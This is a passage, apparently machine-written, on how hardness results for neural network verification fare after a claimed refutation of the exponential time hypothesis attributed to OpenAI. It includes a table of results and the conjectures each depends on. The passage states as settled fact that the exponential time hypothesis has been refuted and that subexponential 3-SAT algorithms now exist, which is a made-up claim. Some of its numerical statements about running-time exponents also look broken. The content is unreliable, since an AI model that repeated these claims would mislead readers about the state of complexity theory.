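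The formula for the running time makes this less surprising. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore constant factors, OpenAI's exponent, n · log log n / √(log n), is about 0.97n for a million variables, only slightly below the exponent of n for trying all assignments. For 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables, it is about 0.05n.

Not every hardness result relied on the hypothesis:

| Result | Conjecture needed to rule out fast algorithms | Affected by the refutation? |
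|---|---|---|
| Verification is NP-complete | P ≠ NP | no |
| Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs | no fixed-parameter algorithm for cliques | only indirectly |
| Enumerating regions is essentially optimal | exponential time hypothesis | yes, no longer supported |
| Splitting on phases can take exponentially many clauses | none, but it covers only this method | no |
| Some formulas have only exponentially long resolution refutations | none, but it covers only resolution | no |

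P versus NP remains open. A polynomial-time algorithm takes at most 2^(c log n) steps for some constant c, and the exponents in the new algorithms' running times grow much faster than log n.

The W[1]-hardness theorem still holds, but it only shows that a fast algorithm for verification would give one for cliques. To conclude that verification is hard, researchers also need a reason to believe that no fast algorithm for cliques exists. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* recalls that such an algorithm would lead to a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. This used to be a reason to doubt that a fast algorithm for cliques exists, but subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT now exist.

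The converse isn't known to hold, so the refutation doesn't provide a fast algorithm for finding cliques. Researchers can still assume directly that finding cliques is hard. The lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* list this assumption as a separate hypothesis, called the "Engineers' Hypothesis".

The bounds on resolution hold whatever other algorithms exist. Together with the refutation, they imply that on a large enough unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formula, the new algorithms almost certainly need fewer steps than the shortest resolution proof has. Unlike the runs of a CDCL solver, their runs on these formulas therefore can't be rewritten as resolution proofs of similar length.
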